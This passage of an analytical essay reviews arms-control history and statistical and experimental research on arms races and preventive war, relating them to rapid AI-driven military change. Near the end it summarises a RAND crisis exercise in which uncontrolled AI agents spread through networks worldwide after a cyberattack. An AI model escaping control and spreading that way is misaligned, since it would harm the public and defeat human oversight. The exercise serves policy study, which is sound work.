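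The 1899 Hague Conference banned dropping explosives from balloons and other new kinds of aircraft for five years. Nobody had a reason to cheat during that time, so compliance is weak evidence of whether governments will keep such a ban once the weapon is useful. The time limit let governments agree about a technology they could not foresee, and it also let them leave without breaking their word. Italy dropped bombs from aircraft in Libya in 1911, about twelve years after the conference. If aircraft had developed ten times as fast, the bombing would have come after about fifteen months, with most of the five years left, and the governments that declined to sign the renewed ban in 1907 would have had to keep the original or violate it.

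### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all planning expensive new battleships. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by naming the ships that each navy should scrap. The treaty that followed capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

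| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, the five powers also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, and to build none above 35,000 tons or with guns larger than 16 inches. Japan accepted a limit of 60 per cent of the American tonnage in return for a promise by Britain and the United States to build no new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The negotiators expected technology to change, so they treated existing aircraft carriers as experimental, which allowed navies to replace them at any age, and scheduled a conference after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments.

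Each power had to report the size of its new ships and the dates when it began and finished them, but nobody had the right to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this was enough because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty advised in 1932 that inspecting the number of ships or the size of their guns was unnecessary. Spies could not tell whether a ship was slightly overweight, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the weight limit by a tenth or more, but that was too little to upset the balance.

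The competition moved to cruisers. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many a navy could have, and the maximum soon became the standard design. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit, partly because Britain insisted on keeping 70 cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 capped cruisers. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records that it also extended the pause in building capital ships through 1936. The British Official Wireless' *First Lord Explains* reported that the United States, which had planned 23 heavy cruisers, would complete no more than 15 before 1936, and that Japan would stay at 12.

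Many Japanese admirals thought even this was too little. Roger Dingman's history for the U.S. Naval Institute describes how Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the London treaty approved. An assassin shot him six weeks later, and he died after months of illness. Opponents of the treaty gradually took over the navy. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, demanded parity with Britain and the United States, and walked out of the next conference in January 1936 when they refused. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

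This is not much like Aschenbrenner's breakout. Japan left the naval treaties openly, and its first battleship free of the limits, the *Yamato*, entered service in December 1941, a few days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. By then aircraft carriers were starting to make battleships obsolete. Japan's later secrecy does give Aschenbrenner some support. Espionage had worked well against shipyards that made little effort at secrecy, but once Japan decided to hide what it was building, it succeeded. American intelligence did not learn the true size of the *Yamato*'s guns until after the war.

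Critics such as the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, recent historians are more in agreement that the treaties saved money and improved relations while international conditions were good, but did not stop naval officers from competing. American officers, short of battleships and Pacific bases, put more thought into carriers and long-range submarines. The limits on battleships may therefore have sped up the development of the weapons that replaced them.

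### Missile defences and launchers, 1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down incoming warheads. If one side could stop the few missiles that survived its own first strike, the other side's second-strike force would no longer deter it, and the other side would have an obvious reason to build more missiles. In the ABM Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to defend no more than two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. They also agreed to discuss limits on any future ABM system based on different physical principles. Two years later, they reduced the number of permitted sites to one each.

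On the same day they signed a five-year Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It froze the number of launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes on submarines. The United States had 1,054 silos and was allowed up to 710 tubes, while the Soviet Union had about 1,600 silos and was allowed up to 950.

Each side used satellites to check that the other was complying. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them, and a joint commission met to discuss complaints. Coe and Vaynman note that talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and they credit better satellites for the later success.

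But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The United States had just begun to field multiple independently targetable warheads, known as MIRVs, which let one missile attack several targets. During the 1970s it completed a force of 550 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each, and it filled the 496 tubes of 31 submarines with missiles that carried about ten each. Together these 1,046 launchers held some 6,600 warheads, and all of them were legal. The two governments had discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970. Washington asked for inspections that Moscow would not accept, and Moscow proposed a ban that still allowed testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up.

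American negotiators left MIRVs unrestricted at least partly on purpose. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims that governments pursue in such talks (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in negotiating the ABM Treaty. The launcher freeze stopped a Soviet build-up while leaving the United States free to use its lead in MIRVs. That lead was short because the Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

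SALT I expired in October 1977, though both sides kept observing it while they negotiated a successor. The ABM Treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice. Its limits held for thirty years while radars, computers and interceptors improved, but it is hard to say how much missile defense it prevented. The United States shut down its only missile defense site in 1976, within months of completing it, because Soviet missiles could easily have overwhelmed it. In the 1970s, at least, the treaty may have banned defenses that neither country would have built.

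### Can monitoring keep up with a cheat?

None of these agreements ended in a secret breakout, but battleships and silos are slow to build. Coe and Vaynman's model helps show how much build time matters. In the model, one state promises not to arm, and its rival gives it better terms for as long as it seems to comply.

In an invented example, keeping the agreement is worth 10 to the first state, a successful breakout is worth 30, and getting caught leaves it with nothing. An attempt that fails undetected leaves it with 10. If the state has a 10 per cent chance of finishing the weapon before its rival can react, the rival needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting an unfinished attempt to make cheating unattractive.

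| Chance of finishing the weapon before the rival reacts | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 26 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 35 per cent | Even certain detection is not enough |

If research went ten times as fast while inspectors kept to the same schedule, a 3 per cent chance that the research succeeds between visits would rise to about 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Monitoring that had been ample would then be inadequate. Aschenbrenner is right that speed makes agreements harder to keep, although faster inspection could offset this.

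Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting the weapon. A state whose rival broke the agreement would then be no worse off than if it had never signed, because the rival would have armed anyway. This depends on their assumption that a state can arm only modestly before the other side can respond, which would be false if a technology let states arm fast enough. A state that has kept an agreement may also have lost some of its ability to respond. British capacity to make heavy guns and armour shrank during the pause in battleship building, and in the late 1930s Britain had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia.

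In practice, monitoring reveals more than whether a state is complying, and this is their main explanation for why arms control is so rare. Inspections strict enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have required, because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France, which relied on a British guarantee, to find out.

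Iraq faced a worse version of the problem before the American invasion of 2003. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did not prove its innocence because the office that hid its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein's life, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding something.

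Negotiators have sometimes found a way around this problem. In talks on a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range land-based missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At one factory that also made permitted missiles, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing its design. Politics also helped. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises Vaynman's later argument that changes of leadership can create opportunities for arms control, which would fit Mikhail Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985.

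Such a sensor works on a large object leaving a known gate. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because cyber weapons are not large physical objects that anyone can tell apart from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

Detecting violations is also useless if nobody acts on them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This argument is a serious objection to relying on the model, which assumes that punishment follows detection.

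### Measures that need no treaty

A state can build a survivable nuclear force without other states' consent, and its rival does not have to trust or inspect it. But of all the safeguards that came out of the Cold War, this one depends most on slow technological change, because missile submarines have to remain hard to detect for decades.

Reconnaissance satellites also need no agreement, though SALT I protected them. They can monitor new missiles well as long as the missiles are large and stay in fixed places. They are less effective at monitoring mobile launchers and cannot photograph the inside of a laboratory. They also have a military use that other safeguards lack, since a government can use the same photographs to count its rival's silos and to target them.

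The hotline of 1963 was a pair of teleprinter links, not a telephone. Each government wrote in its own language and the other translated, which gave leaders a text to study and some time to think. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft flying toward the area were going to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet leaders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

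New weapons do not make a hotline obsolete, but writing messages, translating them and deciding how to respond take time, so it would help little in a crisis that lasted only minutes. Governments may also be slow to learn from their scares. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms did much to make governments more willing to negotiate.

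The United States and the Soviet Union needed an agreement to set rules for their ships at sea, but it did not limit weapons. Their warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. Naval officers met privately every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters continued, but participants on both sides thought they became less common.

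This arrangement remained useful as weapons changed because it governed behaviour. A rule against aiming at another ship applies whatever missiles a ship carries, and a navy can follow it without revealing secrets. But the arrangement assumes that each side can see what the other is doing, which is much harder when the act is an intrusion into a computer network.

### New START and after

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. For the treaty's last three years, each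 side therefore had to check the other's compliance mostly without the other's cooperation.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not holding talks. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits for a year if Washington did the same, but President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. In September, a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

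Either country could exceed the old limits fairly quickly, because both have missiles that carry fewer warheads than they could. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report for Russian state media, quotes a Russian diplomat who said that Washington had confirmed it was ready to use this spare capacity, although it was not yet talking about increasing its warheads. SALT I also left room to add warheads to existing missiles. Satellites can count the missiles, but only inspectors or a rival's own declarations can give much confidence about how many warheads each one carries.

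On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement laid out no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it set no timetable. China has little reason to accept a cap. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Inspections would also be riskier for China, because each missile they help locate is a larger share of its small force. However, Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

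### Conditions for success

The limits that held applied to things a rival could count without entering secret sites, or with access that both sides had restricted enough to feel safe. Cheating also took longer to give an advantage than the other side needed to detect it and respond. A battleship took about four years to build, and a few extra silos added little to a force of a thousand. Rapid change threatens this second condition most directly, and Aschenbrenner is right about this. He is less convincing when he cites the Washington treaty as support, because that agreement ended due to a change in what Japan's leaders wanted.

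At the time of signing, each government also preferred the limit to the arms race it expected without one, usually because of the cost. The agreements still let governments compete in other weapons, such as cruisers and MIRVs. Admirals and generals might never have accepted the limits without these gaps, which look like failures of drafting. The treaties slowed competition in particular weapons and saved money on them, but did much less to slow military change as a whole.

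The record is also biased towards weapons that are easy to monitor, because governments rarely sign limits they cannot check. It contains no example of a lasting limit on a weapon that a state could build within weeks in an ordinary building. Such a limit would need inspectors to be present almost all the time, and few governments have been willing to admit them on those terms.

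## What statistics and experiments show about arms races, power shifts and war

Statistical studies try to avoid the bias towards famous arms races by counting every dispute that meets a fixed definition, however obscure. They then test whether the disputes that followed an arms race became wars more often than the others. Most use lists from the Correlates of War project, an academic database that records when one state threatened, displayed or used force against another.

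### Do arms races turn disputes into wars?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers. In 28 of them both sides had been arming quickly beforehand, and 23 of those became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that an arms race was at least an important early warning that a dispute might escalate.

He measured arms races by multiplying the two states' rates of growth in military spending, after smoothing out year-to-year jumps. He meant the result to be high only when both states were arming fast, but a one-sided build-up can also produce a high result. The product is 100 if both states raise spending by 10 per cent a year, but also if one raises it by 25 per cent and the other by 4.

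A bigger problem was that Wallace counted each pair of opposing states as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied most of the wars in his sample. But Germany's war with France in August 1914 was hardly independent of its war with Russia, since the German plan for fighting Russia began with an attack on France. He even counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945 as a separate case, though the Second World War had been going on for years.

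Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the result with great-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. Wallace had not published his index, so Diehl used a simpler rule and counted an arms race when both states raised military spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. He also split the world wars into fewer cases than Wallace had. War followed 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race and 9 of 73 without one. With so few arms races in the sample, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about three times in ten.

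Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by testing different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation in every combination, and the link remained when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. The table includes one of her tests, which used Diehl's measure. The last row uses newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals (states that regard each other as threatening competitors). It relies on a provisional measure of military build-ups and counts a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died.

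| Data | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82 per cent) | 3 of 71 (4 per cent) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23 per cent) | 9 of 73 (12 per cent) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26 per cent) | 17 of 204 (8 per cent) |
| Newer data on rivals | 2,324 | 20 of 95 (21 per cent) | 180 of 2,229 (8 per cent) |

The effect shrank mostly because of how researchers counted the world wars. Even so, in the two larger samples, disputes that followed an arms race became wars about three times as often as other disputes. None of the results in the table support the old advice that preparing for war keeps the peace. But about three-quarters of the arms-race disputes in Sample's data ended without a war, and in the newer data 180 of the 200 wars had no arms race before them.

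In later work, Sample found that the link between arms races and war among major powers held before the Second World War but not after it. The United States and the Soviet Union had many disputes in which both sides were arming and no war followed. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious explanation, but after 1945 there were also fewer great powers, and two of them led most of the others in opposing blocs. The statistics alone therefore can't show how much of the difference nuclear weapons caused.

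### Arming because of a quarrel

Two states may arm against each other because they already expect to fight. India and Pakistan, for example, both claim Kashmir, which gives them a reason to buy weapons and to use them. If such disputes cause both the arms race and the war, stopping the arms race might do little to prevent the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) argued in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* that Sample's evidence had not settled whether this is the case. They called for tests of whether arms races cause war directly, cause it indirectly, or merely accompany it.

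In one such test, published in 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison looked for arms races only among strategic rivals. They identified the races before considering whether a dispute had occurred. A study that starts with disputes would leave out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding them. They still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. The comparison in the table's newer data is also limited to rivals, and the gap there is about as large as in Sample's data.

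Some rivalries are much more bitter than others, though. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011) took account of how long each rivalry had lasted, and found that arms races were more common between established rivals and were linked to war mainly in those rivalries. An arms race between two states with no history of hostility would then be less alarming than the averages suggest. The United States and China, the two countries that writers on AI most often discuss, already regard each other as rivals.

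Arms races probably add to the risk of war, but probably by less than the threefold difference suggests. Researchers can't randomly assign arms races to countries, and governments know things about their rivals that aren't in any database. A government that has secretly concluded that war is coming will usually buy weapons first. The war would then look like an effect of the arms race even if the purchases did nothing to cause it.

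### What spending figures miss

All these studies define an arms race by how quickly military budgets grow. This makes them weak evidence about rapid technological change, because spending and technology can change independently. British naval spending barely changed in the three years after 1905, even as the *Dreadnought* made the rest of the British battle fleet second-rate. By Diehl's rule, Britain was not racing in those years, although Germany was expanding its navy.

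Budgets can also rise quickly with little change in weapons. A study based on spending would treat the Russian and German army increases before 1914 as a better example of an arms race than the switch from wooden ships to ironclads.

Studies of national power have a similar problem. Many use an index that combines military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population, but does not measure the quality of weapons. By this index China overtook the United States in the 1990s, soon after the Gulf War had shown how far ahead American technology was. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel reported in 2019 that comparing two states' scores on the index predicted the outcome of their disputes barely better than always guessing a stalemate.

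A good test of whether faster invention tends to precede war would need a long historical record of how fast weapons were improving, preferably with separate figures for ships, missiles, sensors and so on. Nobody in this debate has used such a record, so the statistics can only show whether rapid arming and shifts in overall power tend to precede war.

### Fast and slow shifts in power

Kim and Morrow combined a formal model with data on great powers in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992). They found that how fast one state gained on another made little difference to the chance of war. In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight when it is unhappy with the existing settlement, when it is more inclined to take risks, and when it expects small losses from a war.

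Their explanation is that states can foresee most shifts in power. They therefore expect a rising state to press its demands as it grows and its rival to concede a little at a time, so that grievances do not build up until they cause a major war. They also see nothing special about the moment when one state overtakes another. A rise to 70 per cent of a rival's strength should affect a state's demands in much the same way as a rise to 100 or 130 per cent.

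Kim and Morrow argue that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, so great wars must begin as small ones that other powers join. The First World War fits this pattern, since it started with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia. But Moltke wanted an early war even though he expected it to exhaust Germany, which suggests that leaders do not always reason this way.

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) found more support for the preventive-war argument. Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and compared the forecasts with the record of wars. When a state's expected chance of winning a later war rose, its rivals became more likely to attack it. This test is closer to the theory than one based on past growth. However, it uses the researchers' forecasts in place of those of leaders, who may be badly wrong about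 the future, as US leaders were about the first Soviet bomb.

Their measure of power shifts explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in conflict, but war is so rare that even a large increase in risk would explain very little of it. As an invented example, suppose that a pair of states normally has a 1 in 1,000 chance of war each year, that a rapid power shift triples this to 3 in 1,000, and that a tenth of pairs face such a shift. Knowing which pairs face one would explain only about 0.03 per cent of the variation in war. The weak fit therefore shows that power shifts are a poor guide to when a particular war will happen, but it does not show how much they raise the risk.

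Many rapid shifts ended peacefully. Britain gave up much of its influence in the Western Hemisphere when the United States was growing fastest, and nobody attacked Japan over its economic rise in the 1980s. A declining state can sometimes stop its rival's rise by offering a generous settlement. Britain and Russia competed in Central Asia for decades before settling their dispute by treaty in 1907. If the same conditions encourage both preventive war and such settlements, power shifts should be only loosely connected to war.

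Graham Allison's list of rising powers that challenged a ruling one seems to suggest the opposite, since 12 of its 16 cases ended in war. But Allison chose cases that historians already considered important, so the list probably over-represents wars. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous* examines twelve great-power shifts between 1860 and 1945 and argues that war is likely when the declining state plans to win by rapid manoeuvre, and unlikely when it expects to wear its enemy down. This would fit Germany in 1914. However, twelve cases is a small sample, and a government that already wants a preventive war has good reason to plan for rapid manoeuvre.

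Past power shifts also cover only a narrow range of speeds. If one economy grows three percentage points a year faster than another, it takes about 23 years to double its relative size. If the difference were ten times as large, it would take less than three years. The finding that speed made little difference comes from slow shifts like the first. Gradual concessions that might keep up with a rival rising over a generation might fail completely if it rose during a single government's term.

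### Weapons that favour the attacker

In a 2000 article and a later book, Keir Lieber tested the theory that an offensive advantage makes war more likely. He studied railways, improved artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons, and found little sign that leaders went to war because they thought technology favoured attack. Hitler, for instance, intended to expand Germany by force before anyone had shown what massed tanks could do. Lieber also thinks German leaders in 1914 understood defensive firepower better than Van Evera allows.

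Karen Ruth Adams reported in 2003 that great powers suffered more attacks and conquests in periods when offence had the advantage. In 2005, Yoram Haftel, Yoav Gortzak and Kevin Sweeney found little statistical support for offence-defence theory. Such studies can easily disagree because researchers usually give the whole world a single score for the offence-defence balance, which may stay the same for decades. Two centuries of data may then contain only a handful of separate periods, and scoring one of them differently can change the result.

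These tests also combine effects that Fearon separated, such as a better chance of winning and smaller losses from fighting. They give little reason to assume that an AI system that helps attackers would be enough to cause a war. They are even less useful for judging what happens if the balance changes several times within a few years, because they cover no period in which that happened.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

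A rival's nuclear programme is the closest historical parallel to an abrupt power shift that other governments can foresee. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities to delay a bomb, or seriously considered doing so. They found that attacks were more likely when a government believed that the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks much less than earlier scholars had argued. A history of violent conflict between the two states was also an important predictor. In 2020 other researchers reproduced this estimate from the original data, which rules out a calculation error but does not test the finding on new cases.

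Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes more than a dozen attacks on the facilities or materials of states without nuclear weapons. Most happened during wars that started for other reasons. Britain and its allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway from 1942, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its heavy water to Germany. Iran bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded, and Iraq later bombed the unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr several times. Outside such wars, the clearest examples are the Israeli raids on Osiraq in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007.

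States also came close to attacking nuclear programmes in several cases. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help to attack a South African plant in the 1970s. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the North Korean crisis of 1994, later said that the United States had been prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's programme. An agreement ended that crisis for a time.

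Most nuclear programmes were never attacked, which suggests that an expected jump in power is not enough to cause a preventive strike. Israel did not attack Algeria's facilities, even though Algeria may have wanted a bomb and the two countries had poor relations. Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because they had not fought a major war against each other. The target's type of government also seems to matter. All the states without nuclear weapons that were attacked in his survey were undemocratic, although democracies such as Britain, France and India also built bombs. This pattern is hard to interpret because democracies' enemies are usually autocracies.

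Fuhrmann puts more weight on the risks of attacking than the statistical study does. He thinks that fear of a wider war helped restrain the United States over China and North Korea, and that fear of condemnation restrained India over Kahuta. Both conclusions may be right, because governments that feel very threatened may attack despite high risks that might deter less threatened ones.

The attacks on Iran provide new cases for testing these ideas. In June 2025 Israel struck Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and American bombers then hit the facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting lasted twelve days. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, in a much larger war in which they also targeted Iran's leaders and missile forces.

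Iran fits the profile Fuhrmann described. It had an authoritarian government and a long record of hostility to both attackers, Israel and the United States, and it had exchanged missiles directly with Israel as recently as 2024. But he had expected a strike to be less attractive because Iran's programme was spread over many sites. When Israel bombed Iraq and Syria, it needed to destroy only one main facility in each. He had also listed a possible closure of the Strait of Hormuz among the costs that might deter the United States. The United States attacked anyway, and Iran did disrupt shipping in the strait in 2026. This supports Fuhrmann and Kreps's claim that threatened states are willing to accept high costs.

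By 2025, Iran's enrichment programme had been public knowledge for more than twenty years. Iran held over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and Israel had damaged Iran's air defences the previous autumn. The programme had advanced slowly, without a sudden technical breakthrough, but it became a target once it was near an important threshold and an attack looked unusually easy. The second war began only eight months after the first, which suggests that bombing had not eased the attackers' fears for long.

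The 2026 war is not a pure example of preventive war. The attackers had aims besides delaying a bomb, and they were far stronger than Iran, as Israel was than Syria when it attacked there. A preventive attack on an equal is much more dangerous, and the record of strikes on nuclear programmes contains no good example of one.

### Preventive war in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can create a power shift and see what people do. For example, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned the conditions that make a rising player's promises unreliable in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*. Because the assignment is random and the players have no old quarrels, past rivalry can't explain why one group fights more than another.

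Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested Fearon's model with a bargaining game. One player proposes how to divide a prize, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to war, represented by a costly lottery for the whole prize. Both players know that their chances in this lottery will change. After each peaceful round, the game continues with a fixed probability, which Tingley varied across versions of the game.

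Tingley's players fought more when the game was likely to continue, and the effect was clearer once they had some experience. The bargaining model predicted this. In its worked example, a state about to weaken had more to lose when more periods remained. In many other games, by contrast, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again, because they can reward and punish each other later.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a larger set of experiments with students at a university in Nanjing. In the game, a rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. If the declining player accepts, they divide another 10 tokens in a second stage, when the rising player is stronger. A fight at either stage is over all 20 tokens and costs each player a fixed amount.

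In the basic version, the declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning at first and 30 per cent later, and fighting costs 5 tokens. Fighting at once earns 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player can offer no more than 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so a self-interested player should always fight.

| Version of the game | Theory predicts | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
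|---|---|---|
| Basic version | War | 57 per cent |
| Declining player starts with a 70 per cent chance | Peace | 41 per cent |
| Rising player can make a binding promise | Peace | 44 per cent |
| Players can exchange messages first | War | 29 per cent |
| Same two players meet for 20 rounds | War | 37 per cent |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 27 per cent |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 72 per cent |

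When the researchers changed the odds, the cost of fighting, or the ability to make promises, the players' behaviour moved in the direction that theory predicts, but by less than it predicts. More than 40 per cent of declining players kept the peace in the first stage when theory predicted certain war, and about the same share fought when it predicted peace.

Letting players exchange messages reduced fighting more than letting them make binding promises. This is hard to explain with the theory, because the messages weren't binding. The students often used them to agree on an equal split, either 10 tokens followed by none or 5 in each stage. With messages, players whose power was declining rejected an offer of 5 tokens about 31 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent in the basic version.

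Binding promises helped less than they could have because rising players often promised too little. In 42 per cent of cases, the total offered was below the 11 tokens needed to match the value of fighting. Even when the total was high enough, 32 per cent of declining players fought. Some of them were apparently willing to give up tokens to reject a division they considered unfair.

The high cost of fighting was the clearest deterrent to war. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 in the first stage, only 8 per cent of declining players fought, and such wars had almost disappeared by the later rounds. Abbink and colleagues note the implication that more destructive weapons might help prevent preventive war. Nuclear deterrence works on the same principle, but players in the experiment risked only a few yuan.

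The experiment is less informative about power shifts than its main result suggests. The version with the smaller shift lowered the declining player's chance of winning an early war from 80 to 70 per cent and kept the chance of winning a later one at 30. This also made fighting immediately less valuable. If the later chance is low enough, the predicted threshold for war depends on the early chance and the cost of fighting. The students may therefore have been responding to the worse odds in an early war rather than to the smaller shift.

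A direct test of compression would keep the total shift the same and vary only how long it took. One group's chance might fall from 80 to 30 per cent in a single step, and another's by ten points in each of five steps, with the same number of rounds to play afterwards. Neither Tingley nor Abbink and colleagues ran such a test, though it would not be hard to do.

### Surveys and crisis exercises

Survey experiments get closer to real policy by describing a crisis to respondents and changing one detail at random. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) asked people in Britain and the United States about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Support for attacking its facilities was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain, and 11 points lower in the United States, when the country was described as a democracy. This agrees with Fuhrmann's finding that democracies have escaped such attacks.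 Random assignment also avoids a problem with historical cases, in which democracies tend to have friendlier relations with one another. However, the experiment measures only what voters would support, and governments often plan attacks without asking them.

Experiments on members of the public may still indicate how leaders would react. Joshua Kertzer compared experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups usually responded to changes in a scenario in similar ways. So if students fight more when war brings smaller losses, ministers may too. The percentage of students who choose to fight is a less reliable guide to how often ministers would. Ministers have advisers, institutional loyalties and days or weeks to think, and they would be risking other people's lives as well as their own careers, which no experimenter can reproduce.

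Crisis exercises give up statistical control to use people who know how governments work. The research organisation RAND runs a series of them called "Day After AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of one scenario, each with 10 to 16 participants playing senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

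The scenario began with a huge cyberattack whose source the government could not identify. A week later in game time, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer networks worldwide. Before learning this, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. They wanted faster ways to trace an attack, backup systems for essential services, and a response plan written in advance. Many thought that once rogue agents had spread this far, the government might have no effective response.

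War could start if a government retaliated against the wrong country while it was still trying to find out what happened. This danger differs from that of a deliberate preventive attack. New AI systems could increase the risk of mistaken retaliation if they added to the number of possible culprits before investigators had learned to tell them apart.

Four runs can't show how often a real government would make this mistake, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that they do. They use the games to find out which questions matter in a situation nobody has experienced, and plan to look for trends once they have more runs. The games also leave out much of what the bargaining models describe. All the participants were on the American side, so nobody played a Chinese government afraid of falling behind, and nobody could test whether its promises would have been believable. The scenario assumes the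 cyberattack and the spread of the agents, so the participants' alarm isn't evidence that either is likely.

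## How fast military capability is changing now

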